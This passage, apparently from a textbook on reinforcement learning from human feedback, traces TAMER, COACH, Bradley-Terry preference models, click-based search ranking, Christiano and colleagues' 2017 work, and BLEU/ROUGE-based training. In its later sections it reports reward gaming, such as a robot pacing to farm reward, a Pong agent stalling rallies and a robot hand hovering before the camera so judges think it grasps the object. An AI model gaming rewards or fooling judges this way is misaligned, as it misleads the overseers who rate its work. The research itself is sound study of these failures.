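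2. It fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback. For Tetris, Knox and Stone described the board by 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and predicted the feedback as a weighted sum of the changes that a placement makes to them. After each signal, every weight moves by α × (actual feedback − predicted feedback) × (change in that number). If the trainer gives no signal, the weights stay as they are.
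3. It compares the possible actions and takes the one with the highest predicted feedback.

Suppose all the weights start at zero and α is 0.1. A placement creates one hole and makes the tallest column two rows taller, and the trainer gives −1. The weight for holes becomes −0.1 and the weight for height −0.2. For the next piece, a placement that adds one row and no holes has a predicted feedback of −0.2, while one that adds one row and two holes has −0.4, so the agent prefers the first. One negative rating has changed how the agent ranks placements, even on boards it has never seen. Cobot and Sophie used each reward directly, whereas TAMER trains a reward model that the agent can keep using after the trainer has left.

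Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, each trained a Tetris agent. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.9 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned by playing alone.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best result | Games needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
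| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

After three games of human approval, agents played better than agents that had practiced alone for a hundred games, but they then stopped improving. Most trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better. Some of the far stronger programs used the same kind of board description, so the description wasn't what limited the agents. Knox and Stone suspected that the cause was the fixed step size α or the use of a weighted sum, which can rank placements very well without being able to reproduce a person's feedback.

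### Combining approval with a coded reward

The same pattern appeared in 2009 in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one of them. The programmed reward is −1 for every time step until the car gets there. Agents trained by people did much better at first, but many agents trained on the programmed reward later overtook them. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to differences between the two signals. A person's feedback is informative at every step but contains mistakes, while the programmed reward defines the task exactly but gives almost no information early in training about which actions are good.

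They therefore tried using human feedback for a fast start and the programmed reward for the rest of the learning. They took two finished TAMER models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19, and tested eight ways of feeding the models' predictions to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The table compares the total reward over 500 attempts with that of the same algorithm alone.

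| Use of the predicted human feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Add it to Q when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best |
| Let the TAMER model choose some actions, less and less often | Second best |
| Add it to the programmed reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Add it to Q permanently | Better |
| Use it to set the starting values of Q | Slightly better at most |
| Turn it into a bonus for reaching promising states | Little effect |
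| Offer "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the typical one |
| Give it to the algorithm as an extra input | Worse |

In the two most successful methods, the human model influences only which actions the agent tries. The agent still learns the value of those actions from the programmed reward, so a trainer's mistakes slow learning somewhat but don't distort the estimates. The influence fades by 2% after each attempt, so only 13% of it is left after 100 attempts. The weak effect of the bonus for promising states suggests that people's feedback contains information about which action is better in a given situation, but little about how good the situation is.

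Even the successful methods depended on the starting value of Q. Developers often start Q too high, which encourages an agent to try everything. In Mountain Car, each trial of an action then lowers its value. If human feedback steers the agent towards good actions, those lose value first, and the untried bad ones look better by comparison. The combinations worked best when Q started low. Knox and Stone tested them on only one task and chose the best of several settings for each method, so the order in the table may not hold elsewhere.

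### COACH: feedback that depends on how well the agent is doing

TAMER assumes that a trainer will give roughly the same feedback to the same action in the same situation. Knox and Stone knew that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so they recommended giving recent feedback more weight. MacGlashan and colleagues tested TAMER's assumption directly.

Researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without touching the green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, a mild electric shock, and 50, praise and treats. Each dog followed its usual route for two rounds.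 On the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave for its first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The trainers all saw the same step in the same place, but they tended to reward it if the dog had previously behaved badly and punish it if the dog had not. Earlier studies had found only that feedback decreases during training, which could be due to tiredness, but tiredness would not explain a change from praise to punishment by the third round.

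MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the value of the situation if the agent acts as it usually does, so the advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behavior. If the green route is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10, the detour has an advantage of 4 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares and −4 for one that usually takes the shortest route.

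The experiment only partly supports this reading. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of the detour is zero, but people still punished the dog for taking it. They punished this dog slightly more than the good dog, for which the advantage of the detour is negative, though the difference was not significant. Perhaps trainers compare an agent with both its past behaviour and the behaviour they want, and lose patience when it stops improving.

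Still, the advantage explains several observations that a fixed reward does not. As an agent comes to take a good action routinely, the action's advantage shrinks to zero because it is measured against the agent's usual behavior. User M's dwindling feedback to Cobot fits this pattern, and so does the Tetris experiment, in which feedback dropped sharply after the third game even though the games stayed about as long. Such a decline can cause errors in TAMER. If a trainer's praise for a correct action falls from 1 to 0.2 because the agent has mastered it, the model learns to predict 0.2, and the agent may switch to a worse action that once earned 0.5.

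MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s).

This is the REINFORCE rule with f in place of r − b. A person who judges an agent against its usual performance has, in effect, subtracted the baseline. When the trainer gives no feedback, f is zero and the policy does not change, so the trainer can stop once the agent behaves well. The researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours from camera images. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time its trainer reacted. COACH therefore applied each signal to the decision made a fixed number of steps earlier and, more weakly, to the ones before it.

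Both approaches soon moved to deep neural networks. Deep TAMER (2018) replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a network that could take video game pixels as input, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did the same for COACH. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a deep reward model on comparisons between short clips of behaviour, so their trainers never had to score individual actions.

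Nobody can know in advance which kind of feedback a new trainer will give. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds: a reward for the immediate result, a label of 1 or 0 for a right or wrong action, and an advantage. They showed that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under all three, because it weights late and early steps equally even when the task values early results more. They also proved that a version with discounting converges in each case, though possibly only to a policy that no small change would improve.

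The proof assumes that trainers stick to one scheme, which Sophie's players did not. For right-or-wrong labels, it also assumes that feedback never ends, so a perfect agent receives a 1 at every step forever. If training ends at the goal, the agent again gets more reward by looping than by reaching it. For example, if the robot near its charging station receives 1 for each forward step and 0 for each backward step, pacing back and forth is worth 5.3, compared with 1.9 for arriving.

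## 2002 to 2017: Learning from comparisons instead of scores

The people who trained virtual dogs scored the same step differently depending on how the dog had walked before. A score depends on the trainer's standard, which can shift within minutes. Someone who watches two dogs and picks the better one applies the same standard to both. Psychologists worked out how to turn such choices into measurements in the 1920s, and from 2002 onwards computer scientists used such comparisons to train search engines, simulated robots and game-playing agents.

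### From choices to scores

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that when a person compares two things, such as the seriousness of two crimes, their impression of each one varies slightly every time. The impressions of each crime follow a bell curve around a fixed average, and the person picks whichever crime seems more serious at that moment. People's choices disagree more often when the two averages are close, so Thurstone could use the rate of disagreement to estimate how far apart the averages were.

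In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula. In its modern form, if A has the hidden score a and B has the hidden score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

With scores of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))),

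which contains only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and no number of comparisons could tell the two cases apart. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, express this by saying that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so researchers have to fix the zero point by convention. On a suitable scale, Thurstone's bell curve and the Bradley-Terry formula give probabilities within about one percentage point of each other.

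To estimate the scores, researchers look for the values that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. As in maximum likelihood training of a language model, they add up logarithms, and a change of sign turns the sum into a loss to minimise:

loss = −Σ log P(preferred over rejected).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a person who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 1.31. Differentiating the loss gives the correction to the scores after each choice. The winner's score rises by α(1 − P) and the loser's falls by the same amount, where P is the model's probability for the choice the person made. With α at 1, picking A changes the scores to 2.27 for A and 0.73 for B. Picking B, the less likely choice under the model, changes them to 1.27 and 1.73, which reverses their order. Elo ratings in chess use essentially the same rule.

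A reward model replaces the list of scores with a function that computes a score from an item's features, so it can also score items that nobody has compared. SPoT's ranker worked this way, but its exponential loss penalized mistakes far more heavily than the Bradley-Terry loss does. If a judge prefers the sentence that the ranker scored five points lower, the exponential loss for that pair is 148 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 5, so a careless click affects training much less with the Bradley-Terry loss.

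The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons people need to make, provided that their preferences fit on a single scale.

### Search clicks as comparisons

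Search engines in 2002 received millions of queries a day, but their users seldom agreed to rate the results. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), proposed learning from their clicks instead. A click is a poor sign that a page is relevant, because users look at roughly the first ten results and click on the most promising ones, even if better pages lie further down. An earlier experiment compared three ranking methods on a search engine for a university's computer science pages. People who looked at the rankings considered them substantially different in quality, yet the average position of the links users clicked was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04.

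A click is therefore weak evidence about a page on its own, but it can be used to compare the page with others that the user saw and skipped. In Joachims's example, someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. A user who reads from the top must have seen result 2 before choosing 3, so they probably preferred 3 to 2, and likewise 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. This one search yields five comparisons, but none involving result 1, which had nothing above it to skip, or results 8 to 10, which the user may never have looked at.

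Joachims's ranker scored each page with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of words shared by the query and the page's title. In each comparison, the preferred page was supposed to score at least one point above the other, and training penalized any shortfall. The data came from Striver, a search engine that passed queries on to Google and MSN Search. One training set contained only 112 queries from a month of use, according to *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Cunningham, 2017), a set of slides about Joachims's paper. After a couple of hundred training examples, the learned ranking outperformed Google's for the group of people who had used Striver, but a general search engine has to serve everyone.

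Interpreting clicks depends on an assumption about where people look, which researchers could check. Joachims's *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search* reports an eye-tracking study in which clicks accurately indicated which of two results was more relevant. Radlinski and Joachims later extended the method to chains of queries, in which a user who finds nothing useful rewords the search, and compared the resulting preferences with explicit judgements of relevance. The original rule is still biased, however, because every comparison it produces places a lower-ranked result above a higher-ranked one. These comparisons can never confirm an existing ranking, and a ranker that reversed every list would satisfy all of them.

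Joachims had trained on a log of past searches, but in 2009 Yue and Joachims let a search engine experiment while people were using it, in a setting they called the dueling bandit. An ordinary bandit algorithm tries one option and observes its reward, whereas a dueling bandit tries two and learns only which did better. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) describes how this works in search. The engine mixes results from its current ranking weights and a slightly altered copy into one list, then records which version's results get more clicks. If the copy wins, the engine moves its weights a little towards the copy's. Each change is random, but changes that win tend to be improvements, so the rankings get better over many searches without anyone scoring them. Because the searches come from different people, the weights come to suit users as a group rather than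 any individual.

### Comparing whole behaviours

Unlike a search result, which is a single item, an agent's behaviour may consist of thousands of actions. Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a policy from judgments about which of two actions or courses of behaviour is better.

One reason to learn from comparisons was that hand-written rewards could be arbitrary. An earlier study of simulated cancer treatment gave a patient's death a reward of −60. It used four thresholds and eight scores in all, and the researchers noticed that these numbers strongly affected the results. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) avoided them by comparing treatments directly. A treatment under which the patient survives beats one under which the patient dies. If the patient survives under both, one treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both final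 tumour size and worst toxicity. If one treatment leaves a smaller tumour but is more toxic, the method draws no conclusion, so nobody has to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth.

Cheng and colleagues generated their comparisons by simulating 1,000 patients, each of whom received one of four doses every month for six months. On 200 new simulated patients, no random mixture of constant doses did better than the learned policy on both tumour and toxicity. This is a modest success, because each constant dose was also the best available compromise for some balance between the two.

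Their experiments with standard control problems show a more practical advantage. An existing method learned from a situation only if one action clearly beat all the others. With 17 possible actions, this seldom happened, and the method discarded its simulations of all other situations. Comparing the actions in pairs gave up to 136 usable comparisons per situation. As the number of actions grew, the existing method's success rate fell, while the pairwise method's stayed about the same.

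Akrour and colleagues started from swarm robotics, where an expert may recognise good behaviour in a group of robots but be unable to demonstrate it or specify each robot's reward. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) tested learning from preferences on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag aimed to ask the expert fewer questions. Their agent shows one complete run at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best run so far. The agent describes each run by the share of time spent in different sensor and motor states, and learns weights for those states that fit the expert's answers.

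With few answers, many sets of weights fit equally well, and APRIL uses this uncertainty to choose the next run. Suppose that two sets are equally likely and that the best run so far is worth 5 under both. Run X is worth 6 under both. Run Y is worth 9 under one and 1 under the other, an average of 5. If Y is worth 1, the expert will keep the old run, so after seeing Y the agent can expect to hold a run worth (9 + 5) / 2 = 7. APRIL therefore shows Y, since showing X would lead to a run worth only 6. On the Mountain Car problem and a version of the cancer simulation, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

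Watching complete runs takes time, and a long run may contain both good and bad stretches. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed the judge pairs of short clips that began in the same state. They assumed that the judge has an ideal policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it, with errors that follow Thurstone's bell curve. One method for choosing questions drew two policies that fitted the earlier answers reasonably well and looked for a starting state from which they behaved differently. Another estimated how much each possible question would change the agent's beliefs. In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by the second method worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often looked nearly identical. When the task was to swing a two-part robot into a handstand, 25 random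 questions were enough, so choosing them carefully helped little.

| Study | What the judge compared | Judge | Amount of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Actions, by their simulated consequences | Fixed rules | Up to 10 comparisons per situation with 5 actions, 136 with 17 |
| Akrour and colleagues, APRIL | A complete run and the best earlier one | Simulated expert | About 15 comparisons |
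| Wilson and colleagues | Two short clips from the same state | Simulated expert | 25 to 50 comparisons in the easier cases |

All three studies used a simulated judge instead of a person. Such a judge applies one rule consistently and never gets bored, so the small numbers in the table show how informative comparisons can be under good conditions. *Programming by Feedback*, which also trained a physical humanoid robot, Nao, paid more attention to the judge's weaknesses. At the start of training, all the behaviours may look equally bad, and near the end they may look equally good. Akrour and colleagues warned that people make mistakes in both situations, and that these mistakes lead the agent to show them worse options and may make them even more careless.

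### Christiano and colleagues: short clips and a deep reward model

By 2017, deep reinforcement learning could play Atari games from screen pixels, but an agent needed hundreds or thousands of hours of play to learn, far more than a person could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues reduced the feedback needed enough to make human judges practical. Their agents learned from human comparisons covering less than 1% of the agents' behavior.

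The researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, were motivated by AI safety. It is hard to write a reward for a task such as scrambling an egg, and an agent may earn a simplified reward without doing what its designers wanted. The researchers presented learning from people's judgements as a step towards aligning machines' objectives with human values. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the same reason, warning that even a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour.

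Christiano and colleagues say that their basic approach is the same as in APRIL and *Programming by Feedback*, and that their way of asking questions closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They changed that method so that clips could begin in different states, because a complex game cannot easily restart from any chosen point, and so that the reward did not have to measure closeness to an ideal policy. They say that TAMER also learns a reward function from people, but that it uses ratings, requires the person to watch the agent live, and had been used only for tasks that an agent could learn far more quickly.

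#### How the training works

Three processes run at the same time.

1. The agent acts, and a policy-gradient algorithm changes its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model, a neural network, trains on all the comparisons so far or, in the Atari games, on the latest 3,000.

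The reward model gives each step of a clip a reward r̂, and the sum of these rewards is the clip's Bradley-Terry score:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)).

The loss for each comparison is

−μ₁ log P(clip 1 over clip 2) − μ₂ log P(clip 2 over clip 1).

If the person prefers clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person calls a tie, both are one half. The system discards pairs that the person could not compare. A single choice between two 25-step clips does not show which steps mattered, but similar steps recur across many comparisons, so the model can learn which ones people like. Judging recorded clips also avoids TAMER's problem of having to guess which action a delayed reaction refers to.

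Only differences between scores matter, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to have an average of zero. They also removed rules that ended a run based on the agent's behaviour, such as a robot falling over, because an ending can reveal the task. This change also helps with the robot that paced back and forth near its charging station. If reaching the station doesn't end the run, the robot has no reason to delay its arrival. If a judge prefers a clip of it charging to a clip of it pacing, the charging clip gets the higher total reward, and the robot earns most by staying at the station.

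In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips' scores grows. But people who compare thousands of clips sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer is. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. A predicted preference of 73% becomes 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. If a person picks a clip that the model scored ten points lower, the loss is 3 instead of 10, and the model hardly changes.

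Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used the average of their predictions as the reward. To choose which clips people would compare, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. If the three models predict that clip 1 has a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, an answer will show that at least one of them was badly wrong. If all three predict 50%, the clips are probably about equally good and an answer will add little information. Later tests showed that this selection method made performance worse in some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation.

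#### Robots, games and a backflip

The main judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about each task. The longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reproduces their instructions, which told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen". Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours.

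The researchers hid the game score from the agents with a black rectangle but used it to measure success. They also ran the same training with a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

| Task | Judge | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | Mostly contractors | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| The same eight tasks | Simulated | 1,400 each | Slightly better than training on the true reward |
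| Pong and BeamRider | Simulated | 3,300 each | As good as training on the game score, or close |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 each | On most, similar to the simulated judge or slightly worse |
| Robot doing backflips | The researchers | 900 | Lands upright and repeats |
| Robot running on one leg | The researchers | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | The researchers | About 1,300 | Works much of the time, but changes of background confuse it |

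Agents sometimes learned more from people's judgements than from the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random hardly ever passes a car, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, however, even agents trained on the simulated judge's choices never matched those trained on the score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

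The evidence from human judges is weaker than the evidence from the simulated judge. Each human result comes from a single training run, whereas the simulated results are averages of three or five runs, and one of the researchers supplied the judgements for two of the robot tasks. Still, the agents learned from people without having access to the true reward, on tasks much harder than those in earlier studies.

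The backflip is the best-known result because no standard reward for it existed. The robot, a single simulated leg, learned it from about 70 hours of simulated experience and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and it produced a much less elegant backflip. This is one example, judged by the researchers themselves, but it supports the argument that people can recognise some behaviours more easily than they can specify them.

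The cost of human judgement was now comparable to that of computing. The longer version of the paper estimates that computing cost about $25 for an Atari agent, and that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36.

#### Why comparisons, and why clips

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, especially in the robot tasks. They report no figures for this, and Kreutzer and colleagues later found the reverse in their translation experiment. Christiano's team also tested whether the model learned better from comparisons or from exact scores. For the scores, a simulated judge revealed the total reward of each clip instead of choosing between clips, and the model learned to predict these totals. This worked much worse than predicting comparisons in the robot tasks, probably because the size of the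 rewards varied so much. Neither method was consistently better in the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign.

Clips worked much better than single frames when people answered the same number of questions. Longer clips give people more context but take longer to watch. Shortening clips below one or two seconds saved little time because people still had to work out what was going on.

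### Satisfying the judge without doing the task

One test showed why people have to keep judging while the agent learns. The researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, trained the reward model on them and left it unchanged. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so the reward model had learned only part of what makes good play. As the agent improved, it reached situations that those clips did not cover, and it learned behavior that the reward model scored too highly. With new comparisons, a judge could have preferred a clip of a won point to a clip of a long rally.

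The normal procedure therefore spread the questions throughout training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of them were about the untrained agent's behaviour. The rate of questions then fell as training continued, so that the model was useful early on but could still adapt to new behaviour.

OpenAI describes another failure, which more comparisons would not have fixed. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The reward model may have predicted the judges' choices perfectly well, but the judges themselves were mistaken. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. This worked because someone had noticed the trick and the missing information was easy to supply.

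Judges can also only reward what they see in a clip. The standard rewards for the robot tasks include a penalty for using too much force in the joints, but a video doesn't show that force. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from the true reward before comparing the methods. Their agents were therefore discouraged from wasteful or violent movements only when these looked bad.

OpenAI acknowledges that the method works only as well as the judge understands the task. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). Judges also cannot reward a behaviour that the agent never tries. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) addressed this by first having the agent imitate human players and then using comparisons to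 improve on them. Agents trained this way made progress in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must explore for a long time before earning any points.

### Objections to the model

The Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each clip, which pulls the two scores together to reflect that the person saw little difference. But someone who is sure the clips are equally good and answers "tie" every time then has the same effect on the model as someone who can't decide and picks at random. The "can't tell" button separates some of these cases, but the comparison is then lost. Neither answer fits a choice between Cheng and colleagues' treatments that differ in tumour size and toxicity, because a person may understand both outcomes perfectly and still refuse to rank them.

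Judges are also inconsistent. Random mistakes are the least serious kind, since the formula allows for them and more comparisons average them out. Christiano and colleagues assume that judges can make such mistakes however large the gap between two scores, whereas *Programming by Feedback* assumes that they make none beyond a certain gap, and estimates the scores without knowing how large that gap is. Systematic effects are harder to deal with, because collecting more answers under the same conditions would measure them more precisely but not remove them. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the textbook, that people's preferences may shift while they label a long series of examples, although the model treats every answer as independent. The way an interface displays the options can also affect the choice.

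A deeper problem is that disagreement between judges can produce group preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose three people rank three summaries, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each person is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Lambert connects this problem to theorems in social choice theory, which show that no way of combining preferences can meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

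Even when preferences don't form a circle, pooled scores can misrepresent how strongly people feel. If 90% of judges slightly prefer one wording to another, the gap between their scores is log 9, or 2.2. If 60% slightly prefer joke A to joke B and the other 40% find joke A deeply offensive, joke A still scores 0.4 higher. Thurstone's reasoning justifies treating the gap as a distance when one person's impressions fluctuate, because that person confuses similar things more often than different ones. When the choices come from people with settled but opposing tastes, the gap measures how many of them agree.

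A separate model for each person, as in Cobot and the restaurant rankers, would preserve these differences, but each person would have to make many more judgements. Liu and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one judge to another. They list these differences among the problems statisticians should still work on, along with measuring how uncertain a learned reward is.

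The last objection is that comparisons lose information about absolute quality. For text, if people only compare outputs for the same input, each input's scores have their own arbitrary zero point. The model could add 10 to the score of every output for one question and subtract 10 from the score of every output for another without changing its predictions of which outputs people prefer.

This matters less for training a text generator, because the policy chooses among outputs for the same input, and adding the same number to all their scores does not change which is best. A baseline in REINFORCE would subtract that number anyway. It matters more when a system has to decide whether its best output is good enough to show or to refer the question to a person. A comparison can inform that decision only if one of the options is to give no answer.

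## 2003 to 2017: Automatic scores in place of human judges

Contractors for Christiano and colleagues spent about five hours judging clips for a single Atari agent. Developers of translators and summarisers would have needed judgements even more often, because they wanted to test every new version of a system and REINFORCE needs a reward for every output it samples. So they turned to metrics, formulas that compare an output with a reference written by a person. Once the references exist, a computer can score millions of outputs at almost no cost. Researchers first used metrics to test systems, then to train them, and eventually to simulate users rating translations.

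### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, became the usual metric for translation. It measures what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference (p₁), and then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄). The score is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for brevity. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if the reference has r words and the output has only c. Suppose the reference is again "The meeting is postponed until Friday". Every run of words in the output "The meeting is postponed" matches, so it would score 1 without B, but B lowers the score to 0.61.

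ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Researchers often combine this share with the share of the output that matches the reference, so that a summary can't score well just by being long.

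The table shows scores for a good paraphrase and a wrong translation, both compared with the same reference. The scores include the simple form of ROUGE and GLEU, a variant of BLEU that Wu and colleagues designed for single sentences. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, then finds the share of the output's runs that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's runs that appear in the output. The GLEU score is the lower of the two.

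| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have moved the meeting to Friday | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| The meeting is postponed until Monday | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The wrong translation scores much better on all four. The good one gets a BLEU score of zero because it has no run of three words in common with the reference, and the formula multiplies the four shares. Researchers who score single sentences usually replace a count of zero with a small number, but if that number is 0.01, the good translation still scores only 0.02.

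BLEU was designed to score whole test sets. It adds up matches over thousands of sentences, so good translations that happen to be worded differently from the reference affect two competing systems about equally. Using several references per sentence also helps, since a good paraphrase may resemble one of them. But a training method that rewards individual outputs applies BLEU to single sentences, where it is least reliable.

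### Choosing weights by their effect on the score

A phrase-based translator ranks candidate translations by a weighted sum of several scores, such as how well the phrases match the source and how fluent the result is. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003), Franz Och chose the weights that gave the best metric score on a set of sentences with reference translations.

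The metric is hard to optimize because it changes in jumps. Suppose candidate A scores −2 for its phrases and −6 for fluency, and candidate B scores −4 and −3. If the phrase score has a weight of 1 and fluency has a weight of w, the totals are −2 − 6w and −4 − 3w. The system outputs A when w is below 2/3 and B when it is above. Small changes to w on either side of that point don't change the output, so the metric has no slope for a gradient method to follow. Och's method instead computes the values of w at which each sentence's output switches, tests one value in each interval between them, and keeps the best. It then moves to another weight.

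This works well for a small number of weights, but a neural network has millions, and changing any of them can alter the probability of every word. Training neural translation systems on a metric therefore required a different method.

### From imitation to REINFORCE

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons for not training only by imitating reference texts. The first was that errors build up. In maximum likelihood training, the network predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference, but in use it predicts from the words it has already produced. After one mistake it is in a situation it never encountered in training, which makes further mistakes more likely. They named this problem exposure bias. The second reason was that training raised the probability of the next word, while researchers judged the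 finished text by BLEU or ROUGE.

An earlier remedy fed the network some of its own words during training but kept the reference as the target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", this method trains it to write "walk" again. REINFORCE avoids this problem because it scores the network's whole output, and it does not require the score to be differentiable.

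Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work on a randomly initialized network, which in effect chooses each word from about 10,000 equally likely options. Imitation training narrows this to the equivalent of roughly 50. Their method, MIXER, therefore starts with imitation and shifts to REINFORCE in stages.

1. The network first learns by imitation alone.
2. It then continues to imitate the beginning of each reference but writes the last two or three words itself. REINFORCE adjusts these words according to the score of the whole text.
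3. The part that the network writes grows by another two or three words at a time, until it covers the whole output.

The baseline is a prediction of the final score, which a small extra model makes afresh at each word.

| Task | Metric | Imitation | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| German-English translation | BLEU | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 29.2 |

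These scores, like most published ones, are multiplied by 100. They show that the network learned to score better on the metric it trained on, but not that readers would prefer the results, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. The network trained on ROUGE to write headlines had a BLEU score of 5.8, compared with 8.2 for the one trained by imitation and 9.3 for the one trained on BLEU. Training on ROUGE should not have lowered the BLEU score if both metrics measured quality well.

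### Minimum risk training

MIXER scores one output at a time. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, scored many candidates for each sentence and trained the network to minimise

R(θ) = Σₛ Σ_y P(y | xₛ; θ) Δ(y, yₛ).

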